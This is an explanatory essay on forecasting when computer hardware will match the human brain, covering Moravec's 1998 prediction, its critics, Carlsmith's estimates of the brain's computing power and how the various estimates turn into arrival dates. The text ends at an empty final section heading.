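# Predicting when computer hardware will match the human brain, and how long the research will take

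## What a forecast of brain-level hardware does and does not predict

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers disagree about whether they can build it, and when. One long-standing way to estimate a date is to work out how much computing a human brain does, then ask when a computer will do as much at a reasonable price. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that cheap machines with the brain's processing power would appear in the 2020s. He also held that AI performance improves at about the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and so expected intelligent machines to follow soon after.

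His forecast combines three things that can arrive at different times: a machine with enough computing power, a program that uses that power as well as a brain does, and the research that finds the program. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also treated when the hardware would arrive and how the software could be created as separate questions.

Hardware is the easiest part to forecast because there are long records of computer speeds and prices; Moravec plotted 150 computers going back to 1900. Hardware parity is the point at which a computer of a stated price does as much computation as a human brain does on some estimate. The definition includes a price because the date of parity depends on it. By Moravec's estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars each, were already within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power. But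 he based his forecast on a machine costing about $1,000, because he thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer to do what any person can do.

A fast computer is useless without the right program, and the less efficient the program, the faster the computer has to be. Moravec's estimate for the brain assumes "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons accomplish together. It works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. Matching the brain with the hardware he estimated would therefore already require a good deal of success in software.

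Some of Moravec's first readers thought hardware mattered less than he did. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips would give a high-end desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, on problems other than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" programming. His conclusion was optimistic, since Moravec rated Deep Blue at a thirtieth of a brain. Carlsmith, who studied the question more carefully for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar position in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He found that existing computers met the estimates of the brain's computing power that he considered most plausible. He added that this did not mean human-level AI was near, because creating the software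 might be extremely hard.

Research progress is harder to graph than hardware progress. The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why AI should follow processor speed in fields where the obstacle is how much the programs know. Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances. In his simple model, 1,000 researchers each have a workstation, full AI needs a machine a million times faster, and the cost of computing halves every year. The workstations reach the target in year 20. If all but ten of the researchers are dismissed and the savings are spent on supercomputers, the remaining ten have enough computing power in year 14.

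The model gives a date for the hardware and assumes that the discoveries will be ready by then. Moravec himself doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include how many trials the work takes, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. A hardware forecast leaves out these quantities, which are much harder to find than the price of a computer.

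### Units of computing power

Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. 10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros. Raising the exponent by one is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude, so 10¹⁷ is a thousand times 10¹⁴.

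MIPS is a rough unit. Anders Sandberg objected in the commentary that the number depends heavily on the test program and processor design, and may be of little use for comparing two very different systems. Moravec answered that the standard tests he used usually agree to within a factor of two. His answer supports comparisons between computers more than comparisons between a computer and a brain, which executes no instructions. For computer-brain comparisons, Sandberg expected estimates to be accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

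Later work mostly counts FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 9×10¹⁹ FLOP. No fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s, because many instructions do no arithmetic and some perform several operations at once. Carlsmith put the speed of a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that of the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Neither unit measures memory or the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, and either can limit a program.

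The time computer performance takes to grow by a given factor is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of that factor. A thousandfold gain needs almost exactly ten doublings. According to Moravec, performance doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, a thousandfold gain takes 20, 15 or 10 years. A forecaster can therefore use a crude estimate of the brain's computing power. If the estimate is ten times too low, hardware parity arrives 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years, later than forecast, provided that the doubling continues.

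The phrase "as much computing as a brain" needs a definition. Carlsmith looked for a speed that would be enough, given the right program, for any cognitive task the brain performs. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is made of steel. One can estimate how many bricks would be enough to do the steel bridge's job, though a cleverer design might use fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Likewise, an estimate of a sufficient speed can be sound even if a far smaller computer would do.

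### Running a model and training it

Most current AI systems are models, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer sets those numbers by trying the model on many examples and correcting it. Running the model means using it after training. The hardware needed to run a model is expressed as a speed, in FLOP/s, while the hardware needed to train it is better expressed as a total amount of computation, called training compute, in FLOP.

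Training a program can take far more computation than running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games, but it plays only one game when it faces an opponent. Suppose a model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run at human speed and must go through the equivalent of 1,000 years of experience before it performs well. That experience would take about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, not counting the computation needed to correct the model as it learns. One machine of that speed would need 1,000 years, and 10,000 of them working together would need a little over five weeks. Someone could therefore buy a computer as fast as the brain long before anyone could afford to train a useful program for it.

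Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the learning once, and the maker to copy the result into any number of cheap machines. His $1,000 price is for the computer in the robot.

Training also makes hardware and software harder to separate, because it uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. As Carlsmith points out, a forecast that includes training compute therefore gives a partial estimate of how difficult the software is to create. The estimate is only partial because someone still has to discover which kind of training produces which abilities.

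### What counts as human-level AI

Forecasters rarely use exactly the same target. Two common names for the target are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and HLMI has had at least three meanings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, coined HLMI for a survey of experts because they expected "human-level" to provoke resistance. Their HLMI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

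*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) kept the abbreviation but gave it a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A third version, in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, requires AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task but excludes physical work. The shared name has caused at least one error, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and people then checked. At one point, the review uses Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe a result from the survey by Grace and colleagues.

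That survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 is the clearest example of how far wording can move a date. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of them about HLMI and 774 about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to judge what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

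The gap is very hard to defend, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the other group first had to think about specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have imagined adoption despite the instruction. The gap persisted in the survey's newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

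Other definitions change whom the machine must outperform, or how much it may cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's median expert gave 2050, assuming that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median among the AI Futures Project's forecasters was 2030. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the definitions.

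Moravec's target was broader than either of these. He pictured computer progress as water slowly rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. An AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while robots still fell well short of Moravec's target.

A last source of confusion is the difference between a system that exists and one that is widely used. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives even odds that it arrives by 2034. He also gives even odds that the "diffusion gap" between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs will last less than ten years. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction and add a later stage, when the effects on productivity,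 labor markets or security become measurable. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

### Forecast horizons

The forecast horizon is the number of years from a forecast to the predicted year of arrival. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 has a horizon of 20 years, and so does one made in 2000 for 2020. A horizon that stays the same as the years pass, as in this example, is a fixed horizon.

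When forecasters stick to a date, the horizon shrinks by one year for each year that passes. If they name 2020 in 1980 and still name 2020 in 2000, it falls from 40 years to 20. If they instead bring the date forward to 2010 by 2000, the horizon falls to 10 years, so it shrinks faster than time passes.

These patterns can be seen only by comparing forecasts of the same target. If a survey asked when AI would be able to do all tasks one year and all occupations the next, AI could seem to have receded by half a century. When forecasts of the same target keep putting it the same number of years away, those whose dates have passed were wrong, but this doesn't show that research stood still. People can keep giving the same estimate, which is too short each time, while research advances steadily.

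Moravec's forecast is easier to test than a date alone, because it predicts both when the hardware will arrive and that human-level AI will follow, and each prediction can fail separately. Computer prices and speeds will show whether the hardware arrived on time. If it did and human-level AI did not follow, then either the claim that performance keeps pace with hardware was wrong, or the estimate of how much hardware is equivalent to a brain was.

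### The disagreement about the research

Some people think that general AI will never exist. One of Moravec's commentators listed the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose among the serious thinkers who doubt that it is possible. Arguments about whether a computer can in principle do what a brain does are relevant to this doubt, as is the record of tasks that skeptics once declared impossible for machines, but price trends can't resolve it. The belief that general AI will never exist is much stronger than the expectation of a long wait, which many veteran AI researchers expressed when they told Moravec that "a few centuries" was a more believable period.

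Others suspect that predictions keep placing human-level AI about the same number of years away. Old predictions that gave a date, and surveys that repeated the same question over many years, can test this. The time that other hard research problems took gives a base rate, or starting guess. Measurements of what fraction of the distance to human performance a field has covered, and how quickly, can then correct that guess for AI.

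People who expect the research to accelerate think its past speed is a poor guide to the future. Moravec expected the next fifty years to go much faster than the previous fifty, partly because AI researchers had spent three decades on computers that hardly improved. People now more often base the argument on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Alexander considers this the main reason to expect AGI sooner than trends imply, but admits that he does not know how fast it will go. It could stall if there is too little computing power to run the experiments. Evidence on this question has to come from measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers' work, and from estimates of how much progress each further increase in research effort produces.

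These differences persist even when researchers are given the same definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers in which the outlet Cybernews used a single definition of AGI. In that small sample, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed and 3.9 percent thought nobody could ever build it.

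## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec scaled up from the retina because it is an unusually well-understood part of the brain. Robot vision programs already did some of the retina's work, so he could compare the two directly.

### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It contains about 100 million neurons, and about a million nerve fibers carry its output along the optic nerve to the rest of the brain. According to Moravec, each fiber signals either an edge or motion in one patch of the image. An edge is a change in brightness from one point to the next, and motion is a change in brightness over time. He estimated that the retina outputs about ten images per second, each with a million points.

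Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion in comparable video. Matching the retina's million detections, repeated ten times a second, would therefore take 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain's volume is 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec took to be about 100,000 times the retina's. If brain tissue does as much computing as the same volume of retina, matching the whole brain would take 1,000 × 100,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

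The factor of 100,000 is uncertain because estimates of the retina's weight differ. In later work, Moravec gave the weight as 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, and he rounded this up to 100,000. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put the retina at 0.4 grams. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists both figures. Using Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 million MIPS.

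One of Moravec's two checks on his result uses memory. He assumed that the brain stores most of its memory in its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other, and that each synapse holds about one byte. That comes to 100 million megabytes. Computers have generally had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so this figure is consistent with his estimate of the brain's speed.

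This is weak support. As Moravec explained, the ratio of speed to memory persists because buyers spend their next dollar on whichever they need more, and special-purpose machines such as video processors depart from it widely. The byte per synapse was a round guess. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collected are between a quarter of a bit and five bits per synapse, less than the eight bits in a byte.

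The other check uses Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its specialized chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so closely matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency. The same match would imply a brain of about 10 million MIPS if the efficiency were a third, or about a billion MIPS if it were a three-hundredth.

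Computers and people also choose chess moves in very different ways. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, noted that a chess computer typically analyzed between a million and a billion positions per move. A human master has time for a few dozen and relies on recognizing some 50,000 memorized situations. Equal skill at chess is therefore poor evidence of equal computing power. Deep Blue was also much less powerful outside chess. Moravec (1998), in *MIPS and megabytes*, put its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS.

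### Objections from the first readers

Sandberg criticized MIPS as a unit and also doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina is highly optimized and regular, and it has to be flat. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Sandberg thought the two tissues differ too much to compare by volume, so he compared numbers of neurons. With 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons in the brain and 10⁸ in the retina, the ratio is 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

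His ratio implies the opposite, that Moravec's estimate is 10 to 100 times too large, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Even the top of this range is doubtful, because it assumes the brain has 10¹² neurons. Carlsmith considers that too many and cites a 2009 count of about 86 billion.

Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the structure of the cortex, was higher than Moravec's. He grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 neurons, with each column representing a single state, and took the number of columns to be about 10⁸. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS. Thirty billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10⁸, and because the number of links grows with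 the square of the number of columns, using this unrounded figure would make his answer nine times higher.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one neuron twice the size. He accepted that the retina might be unrepresentative but did not know in which direction. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, in which case he had overestimated the brain. Or evolution may have produced better designs in the rest of the brain, which does not have to be transparent, in which case he had underestimated it. He also objected to counting signals at all, because what matters is the final computation and not "the fuss in doing it".

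Another commentator, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec treated neurons as simple on/off switches. Every neuron contains an elaborate skeleton of protein tubes called microtubules. Hughes wrote that if microtubules play a vital part in the brain's computing, Moravec would have to raise his estimates at least a hundredfold.

Moravec answered that he had compared the output of the whole retina with that of a computer rather than starting from neurons, so his figure already included whatever the retina's microtubules contribute. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. He pointed out that all complex cells have them, and that the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents in a neuron, describes the behavior of neurons in the laboratory very well without them.

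Duch objected to the estimate for a different reason. He argued that researchers could simulate either a few neurons well or many neurons crudely, and that the crude simulations could not do the same job. Researchers also did not know many of the connections between brain structures, or what those structures do. He concluded that speed and memory were only a small part of the problem.

### What the retina and visual cortex imply

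Moravec said his answer to Hughes holds unless the retina produces results that nobody yet suspected. The retina does several things that a count of edges and motions leaves out. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light.

Carlsmith grouped the methods of estimating the brain's computing power into four types. The functional method, which Moravec used, takes the computation a computer needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells and the signals between them. The limit method starts from the energy the brain uses, and the communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information.

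For the functional method, Carlsmith looked at neural networks (models built from many simple units, loosely inspired by neurons) trained to predict the retina's signals. One by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) predicted the output of salamander retinas with a correlation above 0.7, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8. Another, by Batty and colleagues (2017), modeled primate retinas. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each fiber of the optic nerve, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. For a million fibers, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

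The ratio of brain to retina adds more uncertainty, since it ranges from 1,000 by number of neurons to a million by number of synapses. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, while scaling up the neural network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires. The salamander network would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on a small black-and-white image. EfficientNet-B2, which classifies photographs, can process ten larger color images a second using half as many FLOP/s.

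Carlsmith also used EfficientNet-B2 for an estimate based on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The program needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumed that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much. He also assumed that the brain uses 1 percent of the visual cortex for this task, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

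More cautious and more generous assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and nobody knows how much of its capacity goes to recognizing things.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method. A neuron communicates mainly by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fiber to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the computation needed to model each spike's arrival.

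In 1992, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and an assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second, and reached about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith found a series of such estimates between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, which differed mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assumed. These estimates would all be wrong if their shared approach is wrong, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

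Carlsmith's own version uses a much lower firing rate, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, because of limits on the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and estimated the rate in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss large numbers of neurons that hardly ever fire. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, Carlsmith's range gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving per second across the brain. Changing only the firing rate to his range would cut Kurzweil's figure by a factor of 200 to 2,000.

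Modeling a spike's arrival at a synapse might take a single FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs to cover complications, such as how the spike's effect rises and fades. Multiplying by the number of arrivals per second gives his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple rule common in artificial neural networks takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith suspects Hodgkin-Huxley is more detailed than necessary. He thinks the computation needed for learning, which changes the strength of synapses, probably falls within the same range, but he is less sure of this.

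The brain has other ways of sending signals, including non-neuronal cells called glia and chemicals that diffuse through the tissue. Most of them are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. There are about as many glia as neurons, but on one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith therefore doubts that these mechanisms would raise the total much, though he says he examined them only briefly.

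The result depends heavily on counting operations only when a spike arrives at a synapse. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

The method can also produce estimates that are far too high, as Carlsmith showed by applying it to a computer chip. A V100 graphics processor has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its capacity at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less. Counting the parts of a brain may overestimate its computing power in the same way.

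Simulating a small animal would be a good test. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith doesn't think a lack of computing power is the main obstacle, which suggests that knowing the neurons and their connections is not enough to know what to compute.

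### Computation inside single neurons

The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branches that can produce spikes of their own and combine signals before the signals reach the cell body. If dendrites do a lot of computing, an estimate based on the number of synapses could be far too low.

The highest estimate of this kind that Carlsmith discusses in detail comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They trained neural networks to predict the millisecond-by-millisecond output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers, which Carlsmith calculates would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range.

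The extra complexity came from NMDA receptors, which respond to signals at some synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors' effects from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer could predict its behavior. They also expected a more thorough search to find smaller networks that could predict the complete neuron.

Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do much. A hurricane, for example, can't do what a supercomputer does, even though predicting it may take one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task that such a network can perform, like recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons compute far more than simple models allow.

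The shape of dendrites is a reason to expect a smaller increase. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes one FLOP, and deciding whether to fire takes ten. A point neuron then needs 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first pass through ten branches, and each branch applies its own ten-FLOP rule, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the increase can be at most about elevenfold.

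This argument assumes that the model updates synapses and branches equally often. If it updates synapses only when spikes arrive but has to update every branch each millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold.

Other findings suggest lower estimates. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggested that about ten variables can describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. Many neurons may be repeating the same information because each is unreliable on its own. A computer would not need this redundancy, so it might model the group instead of each neuron, which could greatly reduce the estimate. Carlsmith ranked this first among the questions he would have investigated with more time, and he finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing overall. His assessment is based on the neuroscience of 2020.

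### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method is meant to set an upper bound on the brain's computing power without requiring knowledge of how neurons work. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

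An ideal computer with the same power supply could therefore do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased only one bit. Carlsmith estimates about 10²¹ FLOP/s for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and 10¹⁹ with the multiplying circuits in use when he wrote.

These numbers would be a true upper limit only if the brain computed in steps like FLOPs. In theory, a machine can perform very complicated computations while erasing few bits, so the principle alone doesn't rule out a higher requirement. Several experts were still confident that the brain operates far below the limit. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy.

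The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Processors are of little use if data can't reach them quickly enough, so a brain and a well-designed computer that move information at similar rates may also have similar computing power. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100 GPU, which suggests a computing power of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

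The research group AI Impacts instead used a test that measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, and the same ratio would give the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate. They differ by at least a factor of 100, and neither comes with a reason why a brain should balance communication and computation as an engineer would.

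After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that his choice of experts may have favored lower figures.

### From powers of ten to years

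Emulating a brain, or simulating its internal processes, may take far more computing power than matching what it can do. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power emulation would need. Carlsmith reports that their estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behavior of single molecules.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to think that the necessary level of detail lay between networks of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and the metabolome, the chemistry inside cells, at 10²⁵. The participants were not a representative group. Carlsmith also noticed that the method behind the other figures would give 10¹⁹ for spiking neurons, not 10¹⁸.

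In the table below, one instruction, one of Kurzweil's calculations and one FLOP each count as one operation. This is imprecise, but the error is probably small compared with the differences between the estimates. The last column shows how much later computers at a fixed price would reach each estimate than they would reach Moravec's, assuming that their speed doubles every two years.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Years after Moravec's date |
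|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| Sandberg, retina scaled by neurons (corrected) | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 13 to 7 earlier |
| Sandberg, cortical columns | 10¹⁶ | 13 |
| Kurzweil, connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 15 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 7 earlier to 20 later |
| Carlsmith, functional, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 7 earlier to 23 later |
| Carlsmith, functional, retina networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 13 to 40 |
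| Carlsmith, energy limit | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | 33 to 52 |
| Carlsmith, communication (Christiano) | 10¹⁴ or less | 0 or earlier |
| Carlsmith, communication (AI Impacts) | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 13 to 23 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 27 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10²⁵ | 73 |
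| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | 193 |

Carlsmith's mechanistic range covers four powers of ten, or about 13 doublings. Hardware would take 27 years to cross it if speed doubles every two years, or 13 years if it doubles every year. He thinks 10¹⁵ is probably enough and 10²¹ is very unlikely to fall short. Crossing that gap would take 40 years at the slower pace and 20 at the faster one. A single assumption can account for much of such a gap. If speed doubles every two years, replacing Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second at each connection with one means that hardware matches the brain 15 years earlier.

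## Turning the estimates into dates

Turning an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date takes three numbers: the target speed, the speed that a fixed sum of money buys today, and the time that speed takes to double. They combine as follows:

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(target speed ÷ speed the money buys today)

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec's target was 100 million MIPS for $1,000. He estimated that individual AI programs had 500 MIPS available to them in 1998. If a $1,000 computer was that fast, it fell short of the target by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, hardware parity would arrive in about 2016. At the 18-month pace of the 1980s it would arrive in about 2024, and at the two-year pace of the postwar decades in about 2033. If 500 MIPS required a $10,000 workstation and $1,000 bought only 50 MIPS,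 the three dates become 2019, 2029 and 2040.

Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate". A doubling every year would have produced them sooner, so his date left some room for a slowdown.

Moravec did not expect miniaturization to slow down. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometers, experienced engineers warned that miniaturization was nearly over, but progress then sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996 as details neared 0.1 micrometers. He thought that existing techniques would last another decade and that components exploiting quantum interference would then start to replace ordinary transistors.

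### How his target, price and date changed

By 1998 Moravec had been making such forecasts for more than twenty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted how they had changed.

| When he made the forecast | Target (operations per second) | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
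| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first target came from counting switching operations in the brain. The second was scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and the third by volume. Many colleagues thought even the lowest figure was far too pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

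Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, but he delayed the date much more by cutting the assumed budget from $3 billion to $1,000. If speed doubles every two years, the higher estimate adds about 13 years and the smaller budget adds about 43. He cut the budget because the funding he had expected never came. By the end of the 1970s he had stopped expecting an AI project on the scale of the Apollo program, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him.

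His forecast of supercomputer hardware was about right. He had expected 10¹² operations per second by about 2000, and the fastest supercomputers reached that speed by 1998. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. None of these machines was available for robotics, so we can't tell from them whether AI would have followed.

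The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives different dates. It reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Moravec's own account gives dates for hardware at a stated price, not for AGI, which may explain some of the difference. His predictions can therefore look thirty years wrong or roughly right, depending on which one you check.

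### The speed of a graphics card

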